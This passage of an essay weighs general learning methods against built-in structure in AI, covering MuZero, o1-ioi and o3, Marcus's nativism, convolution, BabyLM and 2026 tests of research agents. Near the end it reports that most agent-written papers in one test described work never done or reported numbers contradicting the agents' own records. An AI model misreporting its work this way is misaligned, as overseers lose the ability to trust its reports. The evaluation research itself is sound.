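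*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches possible moves using a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model has three parts. The first turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to predict good moves and the final outcome. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as these predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set new records on 57 Atari video games.

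The sequence supports Sutton's argument about knowledge of particular games. But DeepMind removed that knowledge gradually, starting from a program that already worked, and all the later versions kept the human-designed tree search and convolution.

### Programming contests

OpenAI published a more recent comparison in February 2025. It had specialised its reasoning model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary school students, and called this version o1-ioi. The researchers also designed a strategy for o1-ioi, which was to write 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, group those that behaved alike on test inputs, rank them and submit up to 50.

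The specialised system scored 213 points under contest rules. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit and without the contest-specific strategy. It had also learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the output of a faster one.

This is good evidence for Sutton, but the two models differed in their training as well as in the strategy around them, so the result can't show that the strategy would have been useless for o3. OpenAI still used search with o3, sampling about a thousand solutions per problem and choosing 50 of them by a simple rule, but it dropped much of what people had designed for this contest.

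### What AlphaZero started with

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, doesn't dispute that DeepMind's programs play well. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the claim that they learned from a blank slate. He describes the thinking of any agent as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a is its innate algorithms, r its innate ways of representing things, k its innate knowledge and e its experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for changing weights. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, the rules of Go, a network shaped like the board and a procedure for using the board's symmetries.

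Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no built-in rules, symmetries or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and failed, though he has no direct evidence. If that system could not learn Go, some of AlphaGo Zero's success must have come from the extra structure.

He also points out that AlphaZero's innate structure is more specialised than a person's. People aren't born knowing the rules of Go, yet a Go player can switch to a board of another size or play to lose. AlphaZero might have needed training from scratch to do either.

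Marcus proposed ten kinds of innate machinery for human-level AI. They include representations of objects, sets and places, operations on variables, and a grasp of causality. Another is the distinction between types and tokens, such as cups in general and a particular cup. In a 2017 debate, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun said none of the ten had to be innate.

MuZero addressed some of these objections in late 2019. Marcus had said that DeepMind's programs could not learn the rules of a game, but MuZero learned the consequences of the rules well enough to plan. He had also expected a system for both Atari and board games to need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero played both with fewer built-in rules than AlphaZero, although it kept the tree search.

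Even tree search may not have to be built into the player. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to play online blitz chess at grandmaster level without explicitly looking ahead. But it learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching, so its training still depended on search. Marcus himself thinks people probably learn to look ahead rather than being born with tree search. Reasoning models seem to be another example of learned search, since nobody programmed the particular guesses and checks they write down.

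Marcus warned that success in two-player games with no hidden information might not carry over to other problems. Large language models have since weakened this objection, because very similar networks can handle conversation, code and mathematical proof without a hand-built module for each item on his list. Such modules might still be useful, and Marcus is right that researchers had not systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many tasks.

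### Convolution by the numbers

Marcus thinks deep learning itself succeeded because of built-in structure. "Convolution is the prior that has made the field of deep learning work," he writes. He also quotes LeCun's 1989 paper on convolution, which reported that generalisation improved as the amount of built-in knowledge increased.

A typical layer in the 2016 AlphaGo shows how convolution works. The layer takes 192 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board and outputs another 192 for each point. If every output could depend on every input, the layer would need (361 × 192)² weights. Convolution reduces this number by assuming that each output depends only on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood (locality) and that the same pattern means the same thing everywhere, so every neighbourhood can share one set of weights. The table ignores the edges of the board and the constants that each unit adds.

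| Layer | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Every output depends on every input | 4.8 billion |
| Each output depends on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 120 million |
| The same, with shared weights (convolution) | 331,776 |
| Attention with 192 numbers per point | 147,456 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 40, and sharing divides it by another 361. Sharing also improves generalisation. If a useful pattern appears only in the lower left corner of the training examples, a convolutional layer can still recognise it in the upper right, because the same weights apply there. The fully connected layer has separate weights for the upper right, and those examples would not have trained them to recognise the pattern.

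Silver and colleagues point out that these assumptions suit Go better than chess, where pawns can move two squares only from their starting row and a queen can cross the board in one move. But a bias can be useful without being exactly right. AlphaZero still learned to play chess extremely well, because a stack of local layers can combine information from distant squares.

The number of weights is a poor measure of how much structure people have built in. Attention, in the last row of the table, has fewer weights than convolution but makes weaker assumptions about images. It also shares weights, applying the same four matrices of 192 × 192 weights at every point, but it doesn't assume locality. Any point can draw on any other, and training has to determine which connections matter.

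In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested this difference on photographs. They cut each picture into small squares and gave the squares to a transformer in place of words. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million pictures, the two performed about equally well. With 303 million, the best transformer reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while a leading convolutional network trained on the same pictures reached 87.5%.

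More data had made up for the missing assumption, as Sutton would expect. But convolution wasn't holding the other networks back much. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures and found that they matched transformers trained with a similar amount of computing.

A built-in assumption can also hurt performance if it is too rigid. Silver and colleagues reported that forcing a Go network's filters to be symmetric could help small networks but hurt larger ones, because it stopped the filters from detecting asymmetric patterns. Rotating and reflecting the board instead gave the network the same knowledge without restricting its filters. AlphaZero later used neither method, and it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 games to 40.

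### What animals inherit

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals rely on learning much less than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders can hunt from birth, and foals can walk within hours. Zador thinks evolution has wired much of this behaviour into their brains, leaving them relatively little to learn within a lifetime.

The genome can't contain a complete wiring diagram of the human brain. If the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, it has 10¹⁴ connections. Recording where each one goes takes about 37 bits, so the diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. The diagram would be about 600,000 times too large to fit, even if the genome stored nothing else.

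Genes must provide compact rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Convolution is a similar kind of rule. One convolutional layer in AlphaGo uses 331,776 numbers to specify about 120 million connections. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may favour circuits that generalise well.

His argument explains how brains can have a lot of innate structure, but it doesn't show that machines need the same amount. Marcus points out that a young ibex on a cliff can't rely on trial and error, because a fall could kill it. A robot, however, can fall thousands of times in simulation. A new machine can also start with weights copied from a trained one, whereas animals don't inherit what their parents learned.

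An empiricist could reply that evolution is a form of learning. Marcus calls this one of the weakest objections he has heard, because it defines "learning" so broadly that it covers both sides of the debate. He is right about the terminology, but if evolution could produce built-in structure without a designer, engineers may be able to get it from a search too, such as the evolution that Grimmer models.

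### A child's words and a model's

People need far less language than current models do, which is the most striking evidence that people have something the models lack. At 20,000 words a day, a child hears about 95 million words by the age of 13. The K2-Horizon flagship trained on about 17 trillion tokens in its first two stages. At three words to every four tokens, that is about 13 trillion words, over 130,000 times as many as the child hears.

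This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learned law, medicine, programming and many languages. A more useful question is what a model can learn from as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues started in 2023, limits models to 100 million words of English, or 10 million in a harder version.

The winner of the first challenge did about as well on a test of English grammar as Llama 2, which was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on broader tests of language understanding. The grammar result counts against the strong nativist claim that a general learner could never acquire grammar from the amount of language that children hear. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, since the winning model was trained on the same text many times.

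Training models in ways that imitate childhood did not help much. Many teams in 2023 ordered the text from easy to hard, but this usually brought little or no benefit. In 2024, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Scores that year rose with the amount of computing used in training, even though the amount of text was limited.

In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained models on only 200 million tokens. They used larger models, repeated the data, penalised large weights much more than usual and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that this would eventually make training about five times as data-efficient as their standard recipe. The improvement came from general methods and more computing, without any built-in grammar. It is large by engineering standards, but it leaves most of the gap in data efficiency between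 models and children.

Children also learn from what they see and do. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. But blind children learn to speak about as well as others, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned which words tended to go with which scenes. When it had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a general learner can connect some words to things using a small part of one child's experience. But the test used only 22 words, mostly for visible things such as balls and cars, and words like "if" and "because" would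 be a much harder test.

### Between the two camps

*5 myths about learning and innateness* (Marcus, 2022) argues that anyone who believes in learning is already a nativist, because at least one learning mechanism has to be innate. By that definition, Sutton would be a nativist too. Nativism is then true, but it no longer helps researchers decide what to build.

Buckner's distinction between general-purpose and special-purpose systems is more useful. His moderate empiricism allows innate general-purpose modules for perception, memory, imagination, attention and social understanding, but no innate ideas. On this view, AlphaZero's built-in rules of Go are innate knowledge of one subject, while its tree search is more like a faculty of imagination, which could be useful in many subjects. MuZero comes much closer to Buckner's ideal because it learns how each game works. Buckner still allows more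 built-in structure than Sutton suggests, and the success of large transformers raises the question of whether all of his modules have to be separate.

Browning and LeCun's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* considers whether machines need built-in symbols. Symbols must be handled exactly, since moving the parentheses in (3 − 2) − 1 to make 3 − (2 − 1) changes the result from 0 to 2. Marcus would add a hand-coded module for manipulating them. Browning and LeCun reply that symbols may be cultural inventions, like maps and written numerals, that people learned to use with more general abilities. If so, a network could learn them too, and sending all its reasoning through a fixed module would only hinder it.

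When they wrote, the image generator DALL-E could still respond to the prompt "a beagle in a pink harness" with a picture of a pink beagle. Later results favour their view, because models trained by gradient descent now write millions of lines of Lean, where one misplaced symbol can invalidate a proof. But Lean itself is a hand-coded system for checking symbols, and it is outside the network, as pencil and paper are outside a mathematician's head. So the proofs show that networks can learn to use symbols, but not that they are exact enough to do without a checker.

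Nielsen objects to Sutton's word "ultimately" because it doesn't specify whether general methods will win in five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the known symmetries. If building in a symmetry helps as much as a trillionfold increase in computing, and the price of computing halves every two years, the general method needs 80 years to catch up.

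Built-in assumptions can therefore be worth keeping where people know they are true and learning them would take a lot of data or computation. Smoothness and stability, which helped a transformer predict orbits, are similar but less specific assumptions. Sutton's examples mostly come from subjects such as speech and vision, where human experts could not state the rules accurately. Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator. Language models can now write a calculator's code, but the result is still an ordinary program with exact rules.

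Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes between what the brain learns and what evolution built into it, a distinction both camps can accept. He thinks the cortex and several other regions, about 96% of the human brain by volume, "learn from scratch", meaning that they start with no useful knowledge and learn everything within a lifetime. This is very different from a blank slate, because evolution produced the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and the innate drives that determine what people find rewarding.

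In AI, people have mostly done evolution's work of designing the learning algorithm. Byrnes argued in 2021 that researchers would probably keep writing it themselves rather than have an automated search find it. DeepMind's programmers removed their own knowledge of Go from their program, but they still had to invent a way for it to learn from its own searches.

MuZero's training method mattered even when the amount of computing stayed about the same. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced it with Q-learning, an older method that learns the value of each action without tree search. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

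## How researchers have judged the question

Most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from experiments, while some of the strongest evidence against it comes from theorems, such as those on parity. Researchers have to decide how much a proof should count against a good test result, and they were arguing about this long before deep learning became popular.

### Theorems and test results

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman published an essay about refereeing papers for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He had spent much of his career on theory but thought most theory had little to do with practice. "Our fields would be better off with far fewer theorems," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the blog post *To theory or not to theory* (2008). He wanted more scientific inquiry and engineering. He also listed questions about neural networks that theory had not answered, including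 why networks with very many weights don't overfit (fit their training examples but fail on new ones).

Twenty years later, many of the best methods still came with no guarantees. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, gave three reasons for this in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*. (By "empiricism" he meant the experimental method.)

- A guarantee usually promises a result close to the best in some class of models, but the whole class may be bad. The formula F = αm + βa + c is an example. With small enough steps, gradient descent is certain to find its best weights, and they still give the wrong law.
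- Most guarantees cover the worst case, which may never come up in real data.
- Many proofs assume things about the data that everyone knows are false. Some proofs about sorting documents by topic, for example, assume that a word's neighbours have no influence on which word comes next.

Lipton thought large datasets had made guarantees less necessary, because researchers can test a model on examples it wasn't trained on. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 new examples right, its true accuracy on data of that kind is very likely within 1.5 percentage points of 95%. This holds regardless of how the model works or how it was trained. But the test doesn't measure accuracy on other kinds of data, which is what matters for discovering a law of nature.

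He also gave a good argument against his own title. He suggested that the three most valuable algorithms in machine learning were probably linear regression, logistic regression and k-means clustering, all of which theorists understand well.

### Rahimi's charge of alchemy

Ali Rahimi made the best-known case for understanding machine learning better in December 2017, when he accepted an award at NIPS for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. He said the field had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemy had produced metallurgy, dyes and glass, but alchemists had also believed they could turn lead into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems used in health care.

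In one of his examples, he used gradient descent to train a small two-layer network on a simple problem. The loss soon seemed to stop falling, although the network was not at a local minimum. An older method that uses the curvature of the loss solved the problem.

A loss with two weights shows how this can happen:

loss = ½a² + ½ × 0.0001 × b²

With a step size of 1, a reaches 0 in a single step, but b shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. A step size above 2 would make a diverge, so larger steps don't solve the problem. Someone watching the loss could easily conclude that training had finished. AdamW largely fixes this example by scaling each weight's step separately, but Rahimi complained that people often try such fixes without finding out what went wrong.

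In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has become important in practice.

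He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had done damage before. Gradient descent on a neural network isn't guaranteed to find a good solution, so researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better proofs, even though the networks worked well in many situations.

LeCun's history is a little selective. Radio came before information theory, as he says, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves. The lost decade may also have done less harm than he suggests, since Lipton attributes the success of deep learning largely to datasets and computers that did not exist in the 1990s. But LeCun is right that the lack of a proof was a poor reason to abandon a method that worked.

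Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Rahimi asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, and LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding. Breiman had wanted much the same thing in 1995.

### A worry that experiments overtook

Breiman's question about overfitting shows how a theoretical objection can fail. In classical theory, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data depends on how flexible the model is. Very roughly, and ignoring constants, the gap is at most

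√(flexibility / number of training examples)

where a network's flexibility is at least about as large as its number of weights. For a network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 examples, the limit is √32, or about 5.7. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so the limit is useless. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an online essay from April 2026, points out that if limits like this were close to the truth, a network with even 100,000 weights should be useless on new data.

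In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network of about this size on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network still learned every training label but did no better than chance on new pictures. With the correct labels, it again fitted the training data perfectly, and it classified about 86% of new pictures correctly without any of the usual measures against overfitting. So a network can be flexible enough to memorise random labels and still generalise well when trained on correct ones. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the paper, says that the question of why this happens has come to drive deep learning theory.

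The theorems were correct, but they gave only an upper limit on the error, and people had treated a useless limit as a warning. Experiments can't overturn the parity theorems in the same way, because those theorems prove that learning fails under stated conditions. Researchers don't yet know how often real problems meet those conditions.

Many researchers suspect that gradient descent is part of the explanation, because it tends to find simpler solutions before complicated ones. If so, the method has a useful inductive bias that nobody designed. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* says that today's theory has produced scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with size and data, but only a very rudimentary account of how stochastic gradient descent produces capable systems.

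### When experiments mislead

Experiments can be wrong too, especially when researchers compare a new method with a weak version of an old one. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) give an example from language modelling in *Position*. Researchers had published several new designs that seemed to beat the LSTM, an older type of network. In 2018 Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned the old and new designs equally carefully, and the standard LSTM performed best. The earlier results partly reflected how much effort researchers had put into each design. The conflicting results on evolution strategies may have a similar cause.

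A 2019 review found the same problem in medicine. It found no benefit from using machine learning instead of logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, to predict patients' outcomes.

Herrmann and colleagues think the underlying problem is that researchers present exploratory work as if it were confirmatory. In exploratory work, researchers look for promising ideas and can try as many variations as they like. In confirmatory work, they test one claim fixed in advance. Suppose that 100 versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 95%, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 fresh examples. The best version will typically score around 96.6% by luck. It is reasonable to choose that version for further study, but the researcher needs to test it again on new data to have evidence of an improvement.

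The choice of datasets, measures and ways of averaging leaves even more room for luck. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could rank almost anywhere depending on these choices. They also complain that reviewers expect either a theorem or a better score. This makes it hard to publish an experiment that only explains why something works, even though that is what Breiman and Rahimi were asking for.

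In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 75% of respondents thought a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research, and 8% disagreed.

These criticisms matter most for small differences between methods. Tuning the baseline better can erase a gain of two points, but it can't cast doubt on a machine-checked proof or the results of a hundred games of Go. So the experimental record is strong evidence that gradient descent works very well, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a rival method that few people have tuned.

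### What the surveys asked

According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Sceptics quote this figure more often than any other. About 60% thought that human-level reasoning would need methods that were at least half symbolic. Two-thirds of the survey's 475 respondents were academics.

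Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside a remark LeCun had made that February, that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. But LeCun also uses gradient descent to train the networks he favors instead, which learn to predict how the world changes. He could therefore answer "very unlikely" to the AAAI question without doubting the training method.

Someone might also expect current approaches to succeed because they already combine a trained network with search, written programs and checkers, yet think that gradient descent alone would never be enough. So the 76% figure doesn't measure how many researchers think gradient descent is inadequate.

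The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the survey. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were only a few months old at the time, and some respondents may not have counted them as current approaches.

Other surveys have asked for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest of them. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey in the same series, whose summary describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) gives the answer to one of its questions, about famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Lee (2026) describes a more recent survey by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score such forecasts.

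| When | Who answered | What they were forecasting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every possible task | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 |
| April and May 2026 | The LEAP panel | AI beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |

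The second forecast was almost three decades too late, judging by Todd's example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026. This is a reason for caution about the same community's views on what current methods can't do. The LEAP panel answered several months before the autumn's proofs, so its median may be out of date too. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts have changed their minds and now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year.

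The researchers were wrong about mathematics, but they could still be right about general intelligence, which needs much more. None of these questions was about how the AI will learn, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2050 might think gradient descent will get there slowly, or that another method will have replaced it by then.

### Predictions and what happened

Individual predictions are often more useful than surveys because people give their reasons. Gary Marcus made several in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) and quoted two by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) called deep networks "poor candidates" for AGI.

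| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will be better than radiologists within five years, so stop training them | By 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist, according to Marcus | Wrong |
| Hinton, 2017: researchers should throw away backpropagation and start again | Backpropagation trains all the leading models | Wrong so far |
| Hinton, 2020: deep learning will be able to do everything | It can do far more than in 2020 | Open |
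| Marcus, 2022: scaling may be close to its limits, including in reasoning | Reasoning improved enormously, though partly through new kinds of training | Mostly wrong |
| Marcus, 2022: AI will need to manipulate symbols as well as learn | Leading systems write and run code and use Lean, but a trained network does the writing | Partly right |
| Sublime, 2024: deep networks are a poor basis for AGI | Several of the limits he described have weakened | Open |

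In 2017 Hinton, who had helped to make backpropagation famous, told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. He didn't think the brain worked that way, and he thought a good learner shouldn't need so many labelled examples. The complaint about labels was reasonable, but training models to predict the next word removed most of the need for them and still used backpropagation. By 2023 Hinton had largely changed his mind and was suggesting that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

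Marcus had some evidence in 2022. Research on models larger than GPT-3 suggested that increasing size did little to improve truthfulness or common sense. Given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In a contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry 3 to 1.

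He was right that next-word prediction with ever larger models would not be enough for reasoning. On Chollet's first ARC test, for example, making models bigger did little to raise their scores until they also learned to reason. But he wrongly assumed that deep learning had little left to offer besides scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers got much further using the same networks and gradient descent.

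Marcus made a clearer error in July 2025. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Large parts of it came true within 18 months.

Sublime's prediction has no date, so nobody can refute it yet, but we can check his reasons. He expected an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, to have common sense, and to remember what it had done before. One of his examples was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached a very high level at the strategy game StarCraft II but at first could play only one of the three sides and only on maps it knew. People don't have this trouble with new maps. His objection is much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3. His point about memory holds up better, because models still keep most of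 what they learn after training in notes rather than in their weights.

Defenders of current methods have a better recent record, though not a perfect one. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

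This finding is convenient for Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but his numbers are specific and he says his own forecasts were too slow. But the numbers measure the speed of progress on particular tests, and a method can improve faster than everyone expected without reaching the goal.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report's makers judged that two of its ten predictions from the year before were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

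### Checkable and open-ended work

By late 2026 the disagreement had moved from whether gradient descent can produce reasoning to whether the results extend to work that is hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they say most tests of that possibility measure tasks where success is easy to verify.

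*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent receives the central question of a good unpublished research paper and the paper's own authors grade its answer. The researchers tested agents on two papers, giving the agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders clearly rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The published reviews and agent logs let others check for this bias.

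Larger tests support the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test built with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. That is a strict standard, but 114 of the papers also failed an honesty check, most often because the agent had described work it never did or reported numbers that conflicted with its own records.

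Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing it, and their best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement. The test is close to the question Togelius raised, because the agents needed a new idea and had a score to test it with. But it covers only one method, and an agent might do better at finding a different one.

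Agents do better on shorter and more routine work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. People can test such code by running it, so a task that is easy to verify can still be hard for AI.

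Researchers disagree about how far the present approach can still go. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covers a long-running expert study of AI, which concluded in November that scaling was reaching its limits. Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on how slowly people and organisations change, which would limit the effects of AI even if its abilities kept growing.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work has at least one explanation that doesn't involve gradient descent. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a proof is much easier to score than a research direction. An evolutionary algorithm also needs a score, so switching to one wouldn't close the gap. If that explanation is right, better ways of judging open-ended work should improve models without changing how they learn. If models still can't come up with good research ideas with reliable feedback, the case against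 the training method will be much stronger.
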